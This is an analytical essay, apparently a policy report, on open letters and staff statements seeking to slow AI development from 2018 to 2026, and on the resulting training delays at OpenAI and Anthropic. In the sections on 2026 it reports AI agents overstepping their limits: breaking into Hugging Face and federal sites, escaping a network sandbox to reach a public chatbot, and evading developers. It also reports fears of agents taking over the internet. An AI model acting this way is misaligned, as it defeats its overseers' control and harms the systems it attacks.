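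In 2018, 22 countries wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, 98 backed some kind of legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the rest. That month, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, which may not be binding, and gave themselves until 2028. The countries that mattered most wanted the weapons, and the researchers had not threatened to withhold anything from those countries.

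In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean research university, opened a military AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean newspapers suggested that the centre would work on armed drones and unmanned submarines. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, organised a boycott by researchers from 30 countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), they said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

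The president gave that promise within days, and by 9 April the 56 researchers had called off the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018). His statement, quoted in The Engineer, used the same phrase about human control. The researchers had asked for this assurance before the boycott and received no answer. Taken together, this makes it very likely that the letter produced the promise.

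The president's assurances don't show that KAIST changed its plans. According to MyJoyOnline, the university said its project concerned logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, so he may have promised not to do something he had never intended to do. The letter's signers had not asked him to close the centre or break with Hanwha, and they had no means of checking what the centre did.

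KAIST, which had 60 professors working on AI, risked losing contact with many of the field's leaders at once, while each signer risked losing contact with one university. Ronald Arkin, a robotics researcher at Georgia Tech, thought it "a bit extreme" to punish a whole university for one laboratory's research (Crowder, 2018). But KAIST probably replied quickly because the boycott covered the whole university, which gave professors who had nothing to do with the centre a reason to complain to the president.

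### Six months without a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that the signers wanted the pause to be verifiable, without explaining how, and wanted governments to impose it if the companies refused.

More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Very few of them could have been training anything more powerful than GPT-4, so most were asking other people to stop. Their reasons for signing differed. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn said he had wanted to make experts' growing fears known. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that companies still hid their training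 data and that nobody had stopped chatbots from making things up.

No laboratory paused in response to the letter. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) described OpenAI continuing to develop newer models while Meta and Amazon moved resources into AI, and compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. By July, Musk had his own AI company, xAI. A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, acknowledged in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had sped up "if anything".

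Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not paused AI development because they were caught in a "race to the bottom". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the same argument to Analytics India Magazine, citing the industry's history. He said that Elon Musk helped found OpenAI because he thought Google was neglecting safety, that some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic because they thought the same of OpenAI, and that Anthropic was racing too within two years. Hendrycks concluded that nobody could get the companies to pause voluntarily.

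The profession was also divided. In July 2023 the BCS, Britain's chartered institute for computing, circulated its own letter and said a pause was unrealistic and helped bad actors, according to Fortune (2023). Supporters of a pause did not meet one of Belfield's conditions for persuasion, which is being more united than the other side.

Governments did more than companies. Within a year of the letter, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries signed a declaration at a British summit, and the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act. None of these measures stopped anyone from training a model. The letter's influence on them is hard to judge, because the EU had proposed its law in 2021 and ChatGPT had already made AI a subject of public debate. Aguirre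 himself called the voluntary commitments "not nearly up to the task" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023).

### Statements without a threat

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred experts signed it, including the heads of major AI companies. Sam Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed, yet he signed the new statement, which did not require him to change anything at OpenAI. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the statement had 22 words and no details.

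The statement made no demand and set no deadline, so it could not visibly fail. Its clearest later use was in California. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a bill on frontier models by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cited it in September 2025 to explain the danger of losing control of AI. By then staff could also cite experiments in which models had tried to evade their developers, so the bill did not depend on the statement.

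In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a much larger demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as Hinton, Prince Harry and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The institute's website later showed about 134,000 signatures.

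Very few signatures on the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement came from people who would have had to stop their work. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI signed, but no one from Meta or xAI did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). No leader of those companies signed. The chief executive of z.AI, a Chinese developer, signed, but this did not oblige his company to stop before a ban took effect.

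An employee who signed was calling for a ban on something her employer might be trying to build, and only 14 colleagues across the industry signed with her. An engineer who would sign only if 30 colleagues did would have stayed off the list. The ban has not been adopted. World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination in September 2026, but OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, which explains the call at least as well as the letter does.

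### The right to warn

More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The letter, dated 4 June 2024, asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbade criticism over risks, and not to retaliate by withholding money that critics had earned. It also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

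OpenAI's contracts had threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. The press exposed those clauses before the open letter appeared, as Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, noted in writing to Altman. The press coverage is therefore a strong alternative explanation for anything OpenAI did about the clauses.

California acted on some of the same concerns when its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The bill barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who reported a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It also required large developers to let those employees report anonymously inside the company and to send monthly updates to those who did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, justified such protection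 with reasons very similar to the letter's but did not cite it. The bill's sponsors said that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, so this part of the law required little of them.

Companies won concessions on the law's more burdensome provisions. A panel convened by the governor had recommended whistleblower protections for all employees, contractors and third parties. While bargaining with industry in the final weeks, the bill's author accepted amendments that restricted who qualified, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final protection for reporting catastrophic risks covered only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

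An engineer who builds agents might therefore not qualify. The bill counted an agent evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk, but only if the agent could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The engineer has better protection when her company breaks the law, for example by misleading the public about its safety measures, because California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this wider range of reportable conduct is the law's main success for whistleblowers.

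### Why KAIST answered and the laboratories did not

| Letter | Who had to act | What signers would withhold | What agreeing would cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2015 | All military powers | Nothing | Weapons they wanted | Talks, no treaty |
| KAIST, 2018 | One university president | All collaboration | Possibly nothing | Promise within days |
| Pause, 2023 | Every leading laboratory | Nothing | Six months of progress | No pause |
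| Extinction risk, 2023 | Nobody in particular | Nothing | Nothing | Company heads signed |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | AI companies | Nothing | Some control over critics | Partial protection in one state |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | Governments and every laboratory | Nothing | The companies' main ambition | No ban |

Only the researchers who threatened to boycott KAIST told one organisation exactly what it would lose by refusing. The Maven protest was similar in that it targeted one contract and a dozen resignations backed its petition. Any company could answer the broad letters by saying that its rivals would carry on, but KAIST's president could not give that answer because nobody had asked him to match a competitor.

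But KAIST and Google also faced the demands that were easiest to meet, and two cases are too few to tell whether the threat or how easy the demands were mattered more. A narrow demand is not enough on its own, since the 2024 letter from DeepMind staff was about military contracts at a single company and it failed.

A boycott by professors would probably worry a frontier lab much less than it worried KAIST. The Senate committee's analysis quotes a newspaper report that in 2022 industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models and universities produced three. Meta was planning to buy 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. A company with those resources can do without academic visitors, so an effective boycott would have to come from its own staff or others it depends on.

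No letter on the list asked a company to limit what its commercial agents do without approval. A letter modelled on the KAIST boycott might ask a single company to require approval before its agent deletes files. The signers might be the outside security experts who test the company's products, and they could refuse to test them until the company agreed. The company might prefer losing a little convenience to launching an untested agent.

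### Changing what people can say

Tegmark told The Guardian that he had not expected the pause letter to stop the companies. In an interview reposted in AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter*, he said researchers and chief executives had been privately anxious about AI but feared being ridiculed as "Luddite scaremongerers". The letter's main goal, he said, was to make them feel safe expressing their fears.

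It is reasonable to think that a public letter can help people voice opinions they already hold. Granovetter's model implies this, and the heads of major AI companies signed the extinction statement only two months after the pause letter. But Altman had told an interviewer in January 2023, before either letter, that the worst outcome of AI was "lights-out for all of us", a remark that Fortune quoted later that year. If the pause letter made it easier to speak, it probably did so for people with less standing than a chief executive, and not equally for all of them, since Field and colleagues still heard in 2025 about ridicule in universities.

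Tegmark also described this goal after the companies had ignored the demand, and almost any later expression of concern could count as success. A stricter version of his claim is that the letters eventually made restraint easier to propose. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. That is closer to what the 2023 signers wanted than anything a lab had said before, but Anthropic based its call on its own experience. Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

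The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the pause letter had done harm. He told Axios that its organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with developers, whose help they would need. That only 15 laboratory employees signed in 2025 is weak evidence for his view, because others could equally have stayed away for fear of their employers. Far more laboratory employees signed the pacing statement nine months later, so any damage to the cause did not last.

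## The 2026 staff statement and the training delays

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signers worked at AI companies, mostly the ones that build the most capable models, so unlike most signers of the 2023 and 2025 letters, they could have slowed development themselves. By the end of November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had postponed training on their strongest models. The episode is the best test so far of whether AI staff can bring about costly restraint, but much else happened in those four months that could explain the delays.

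### What the signers asked for

On the *Pacing the Frontier* website, the signers write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

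The signatories wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's Dean Ball wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

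The statement came shortly after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which alarmed many people inside the laboratories, Nolan reports.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the wording was masterful because people could sign even if they believed it was too early to slow down. But this also means we can't infer from the number of signatures how many signers would support a slowdown, let alone how many would stop work to get one.

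Of the 1,134 people who had signed by the end of the first day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list. The total was 1,224 the next day, and Nolan put it at more than 1,300 in early September. So nearly nine in ten had signed by the end of the first day, and relatively few people joined after the list was published. If there was a cascade of the kind Granovetter described, most of it happened before the public saw any names.

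John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that fits Chwe's work on coordination. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies might need some way to coordinate. He also hoped they would start designing one without waiting for the government.

Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, divided the number of early signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% of the three together. The Maven letter had attracted a similar share of Google's staff, around 5%. But the Maven signers were opposing their managers, whereas in 2026 many managers signed too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google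 DeepMind's chief strategy officer. An engineer takes little risk by signing a statement that her chief executive has also signed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools. Anthropic pointed to its June research on AI systems that help build their successors.

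### OpenAI's first pause

Three weeks after the statement, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, gives the Hugging Face break-in as background, along with early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

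OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that the pause lasted two weeks and covered the newest models intended for release. Some of the work had since resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also built a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

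OpenAI continued other work during the pause. On 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and on 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra. On 8 September it announced that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Altman had said that the pause would affect later releases but not the next one, so customers would not have noticed it.

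### Coxon's resignation

On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He warned that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and Axios quotes him as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. He wanted the companies to slow down voluntarily and rules that would bind all of them. But he also believed, as many people at these companies do, that developers would need more powerful AI to make later AI safe, which is a reason to keep building.

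Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a day or two later. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway.

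Coxon had also signed the July statement asking the government for tools. Within six weeks he had given up his job, and he urged other researchers not to use the replaceability argument, that "it's happening anyway", as an excuse to keep their heads down.

Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

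But Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and neither man resigned. They shared Coxon's fears but did not accept that he was right to leave. Fear doesn't reliably lead people to refuse the work, because many of the most frightened people think they should be the ones doing it.

### Rival companies call for a slower pace

That week Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects his remarks with the resignations, the warnings from former researchers and the disclosures about agents breaking out of test environments. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position gives up less by delaying a training run, since it can use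 some of the chips to serve customers.

Amodei went further on Saturday 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown a group of agents working together against targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

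He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

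Amodei insisted that pacing did not mean halting training. He also defended the companies' refusal to pause in 2023, when, he argued, they could have learned little from the extra time because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Today's models do both, so researchers now have something to study. (Whether he would have agreed to pause in 2023 if the models had been stronger is another matter.)

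Altman called the idea of embedded evaluators "great" and said OpenAI would adopt it, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk also agreed that development had to slow down, though thezvi had noted that his AI company was conspicuously missing from the July signatures. Belfield thought experts were more persuasive when united, and the leaders of competing companies now agreed with many of their own researchers about slowing down. But none of these leaders had named a speed or a date, and the only firm promise was to let evaluators in.

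### The government's answer

The Trump administration was already opposed. On 8 September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because China would not. Later that month, President Trump told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). He said people calling for a slowdown wanted to stop American progress because the country was so far ahead of China.

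Competition law was another obstacle, because rival companies that agree to develop their products more slowly may be breaking the law, even if their reasons are good. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He was right about inspections and better security, which a company can adopt alone. But the July signers had asked for a way to slow the whole industry, and companies that agreed on one without legal protection would have taken a legal risk.

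The government was more willing to cooperate on safety than on limiting the speed of development. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. In late September the administration also produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Executives therefore had some official backing for inspections but none for an enforced speed limit.

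### OpenAI stops its strongest agents

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company planned to resume after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system's security further.

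Tools turn a model into an agent, so OpenAI had stopped using its strongest models as agents, at least in its own research. No frontier lab came closer in 2026 to the restraint under debate. The company stopped because a safeguard had failed, and it planned to resume once the safeguard worked. It did not adopt a rule about how much autonomy an agent should have.

OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites that summer. It said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

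Three days later OpenAI postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns that led to the delay. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

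Customers pay for persistence in an agent, so this delay had a commercial cost, and it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Jain had also signed the July statement. The delay is good evidence that staff could influence the release of an agent, but they did it through jobs that OpenAI had created for the purpose, without having to petition or threaten to leave.

### Anthropic's delay

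On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November until at least January 2027. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its trained parameters from theft. More than 100 technical employees moved from frontier development to projects including alignment. Customers could still use all of Anthropic's current models.

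Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted to hold Anthropic "to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself.

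The wait would slow a fast laboratory more than a slow one. Suppose a laboratory takes 120 days to produce each new model with the help of the last. A 14-day wait would make the cycle 12% longer. If automation cut the work to 20 days, the same wait would make the cycle 70% longer. Even if the work took no time, the laboratory could complete at most 26 cycles a year. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. Anthropic would also have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier.

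On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards and "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Such limits would cap AI's capabilities, while Anthropic's waiting period limits the pace of development.

### Why the companies slowed down

| Announced | What the company postponed | Reason it gave | Other pressures at the time |
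|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | A break-in by its agents, and Astra's hacking ability | The July statement |
| 25 September | Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's strongest models | An agent had reached the internet | Resignations and calls for a slowdown |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its behaviour fell short of the company's standard | A White House meeting the next day |
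| 30 November | Anthropic's next pretraining run | A higher standard of safety | A new Congress, and staff fears about unreleased models |

Nolan wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to the July statement. This is plausible, but the statement does poorly on the test that the KAIST letter passed, because the companies' response doesn't match the demand. The signers had asked the government for tools and hadn't asked their employers to pause. OpenAI's own explanation in August was about the break-in and Astra.

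Incidents explain OpenAI's decisions much better than the staff statement does. Each delay in training followed a failure, and in September the company made ending the pause depend on fixing that failure. Its Preparedness Framework may also have contributed, since the company had promised to pause development at the "Critical" level until it had better controls. But OpenAI could have patched the gap in its network restrictions while every other run continued, and its staff's alarm may be one reason it didn't.

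Anthropic's delay is harder to explain in this way because Amodei ruled out an incident as the cause. Most likely, he believed what he had been writing. He had signed the statement in July and called for a slower pace in September. By November, according to Mills's sources, many employees at the two companies no longer trusted their employers to release their strongest models safely. If Amodei already agreed with his staff, it is hard to say how much their pressure influenced him. The same is true of Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

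Amodei does describe one way researchers influence companies without protesting. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that, "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He gives no examples, and he has an obvious interest in presenting his company as a good influence on the others. Still, this is what Hassabis had in mind when he told researchers to vote with their feet, and a researcher with several offers gives up almost nothing by doing it.

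The elections cannot explain the September announcements, which came well before them, but they may help explain November's. Democrats had just won control of Congress, and calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. Much of Amodei's second essay outlines a federal law that would set speed limits on self-improving AI and ban training or deploying certain powerful models unless safety has kept up. A company that already follows a version of its own proposal can tell legislators that the rule is workable, and may also be able to influence what they write.

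Share sales could have either encouraged or discouraged the delays. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, so it was at least postponing a chance to raise a lot of money. But 刘 reports that investors were already disappointed by its revenue growth, and they may not have offered the price it wanted. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion. It announced its delay 11 days later, too late to affect the sale, and with that money it could afford to wait six weeks.

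Coxon and others resigned, but none of these delays followed a mass threat to resign like the one that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. The staff seem to have had more influence through their expertise than through their power to withhold labor. They persuaded executives or found them already in agreement, and some of the staff were responsible for deciding whether a model was ready. If executives had disagreed with them, as Google's did over the Pentagon contract, the signatures would probably have achieved much less.

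### What the critics say

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the July statement was decent by the standards of 2024 but still "softpedaling". The signers began by writing that AI could help create a much better future, although experts disagree about whether the chance that it destroys civilisation is a few percent or more than 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Signers also gave up nothing, since they could go back to training models the same afternoon.

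Thezvi agreed that the wording was soft, but he argued that stronger wording would have lost signers and that preparing to slow down is useful in itself, because nobody could build the necessary institutions during an emergency. That is a good defence of the statement as a request to the government, but it doesn't make the signatures evidence that the signers were willing to sacrifice anything. Coxon's resignation is much better evidence of such willingness, but he was one person out of more than 1,300.

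Others suspect that a slowdown would suit the companies calling for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic's revenue from April to June was more than $11.5 billion, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. If every company slowed by the same amount, the leader would stay in front, and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has complained that technology companies call for regulation while paying lobbyists to stop it, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

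The objection applies to a joint slowdown but not to Anthropic's delay in November. A leader that delays alone gives its rivals at least six weeks to catch up. OpenAI and Musk also supported a slower pace, though they were behind and had less to gain from preserving the existing ranking. Amodei answers part of Karpf's complaint by asking for laws, government testing and outside evaluators, though Karpf could reply that a chief executive shouldn't be drafting the rules for his own industry.

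Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a delay has anything to do with safety. 刘 reports that after OpenAI's August announcement, some internet users wondered whether other laboratories would start to blame safety when a training run was going badly. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they could see why a run had stopped and were free to tell the public. Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators by November.

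## Pay, turnover and the automation of research work

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had influence in 2026 because their employers needed their expertise and mostly let them speak. Neither condition is permanent, because companies can make it expensive to leave, dismiss people who share too much with outsiders, and hand more of the research to agents.

### Pay and unvested shares

In 2025 Meta made very large offers to rivals' researchers to staff a new AI laboratory. Sam Altman said in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although a Meta executive disputed his description. Curi reports that top researchers got very high pay, favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to criticise the industry on X.

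Vesting is the way an employee comes to own the shares in her pay package. Typically a company promises her shares when she joins and hands over a quarter of them each year. If she resigns, she loses the rest. Suppose a laboratory promises Priya $20 million of shares on these terms. After a year she owns $5 million and would lose the other $15 million by leaving.

A $15 million grant does little to stop a researcher from changing laboratories, because a rival that wants her can match it. But if she quits to teach, or to campaign for a slowdown, or because she won't build unsupervised agents for anyone, nobody will replace the money she gives up. Large grants therefore discourage people from leaving the industry much more than from changing laboratories.

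High pay can also make quitting easier. With $5 million, Priya could live without a salary for many years, while an engineer with a mortgage and no shares could not. The effect is stronger when more of the grant vests early. If half of Priya's grant vested in her first year, she would have $10 million to live on and would forfeit only the remaining $10 million by leaving.

Shares also give employees a financial reason to oppose restraint. If a limit on agents cut the laboratory's value by 5%, Priya's full grant would lose $1 million in value, while a colleague paid only a salary would lose nothing. Anthropic's staff still signed the July statement at a higher rate than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, four months before Anthropic listed on the stock market. But the statement included no demands on Anthropic, so signing it was unlikely to hurt the share price.

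Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 changes what its staff can do with their shares. Employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company organises a sale, so they depend on its goodwill even after their shares vest. Employees of a listed company can sell on the open market, normally after a wait of several months. After any such wait, some of Anthropic's longer-serving staff should be rich enough to resign over a disagreement. Newer staff will still have unvested shares to lose, though a fall in the share price would make those easier to give up.

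### Where people go when they leave

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These figures predate the listing and the disputes of 2026, so they reflect ordinary turnover.

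Ordinary turnover is large enough to hide a protest. If a third of recruits leave within two years, about 18% leave each year. At that rate, a laboratory of 1,000 people would lose about 15 a month, more than the dozen who resigned from all of Google over Project Maven. Managers routinely replace that many people, so a dozen resignations would worry them only if those who left were unusually important or gave their reasons publicly.

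Researchers may have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic to choose the more careful company, as Hassabis advised, or because Anthropic was growing faster or paying better. SignalFire's figures can't separate these explanations. Either way, the engineers who moved went on building AI at a company that sells agents.

Safety staff also change employers. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI together. Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024, and Sutskever started his own AI company. VentureBeat reported that their departures added to concern about OpenAI's safety policies.

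People also move from outside organisations into the laboratories. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe their careers. Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI. Wang was an intern at OpenAI, led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute and then returned to OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Before they joined OpenAI, the three had started a position paper with researchers from across the industry on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable.

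This movement of staff probably helps norms spread, because people at competing companies know and trust one another. But it also means OpenAI hired people away from the organisations best placed to check its work, and could dismiss them once they were employees.

### Silence as a condition of leaving

OpenAI's old exit agreement put departing employees' vested shares at risk if they criticised the company, and barred them from mentioning that the agreement existed. They could also lose the shares by refusing to sign. Under such terms, Priya would risk her $5 million as well as the $15 million she had not yet earned, so she could no longer rely on her savings to make her independent.

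Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign. He has said the shares he expected to lose were about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would give up that much, particularly if they thought their criticism would change little.

The news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, and within days OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. The publicity changed OpenAI's policy, but the company gave up only a way of punishing critics.

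OpenAI's other assurances were harder to judge. When current and former employees asked that June for a right to warn the public, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios. Many of the committee's members sat on OpenAI's board. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, five senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

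### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, at the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI asked to examine its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. The three credit her with coining the term "pacing".

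OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

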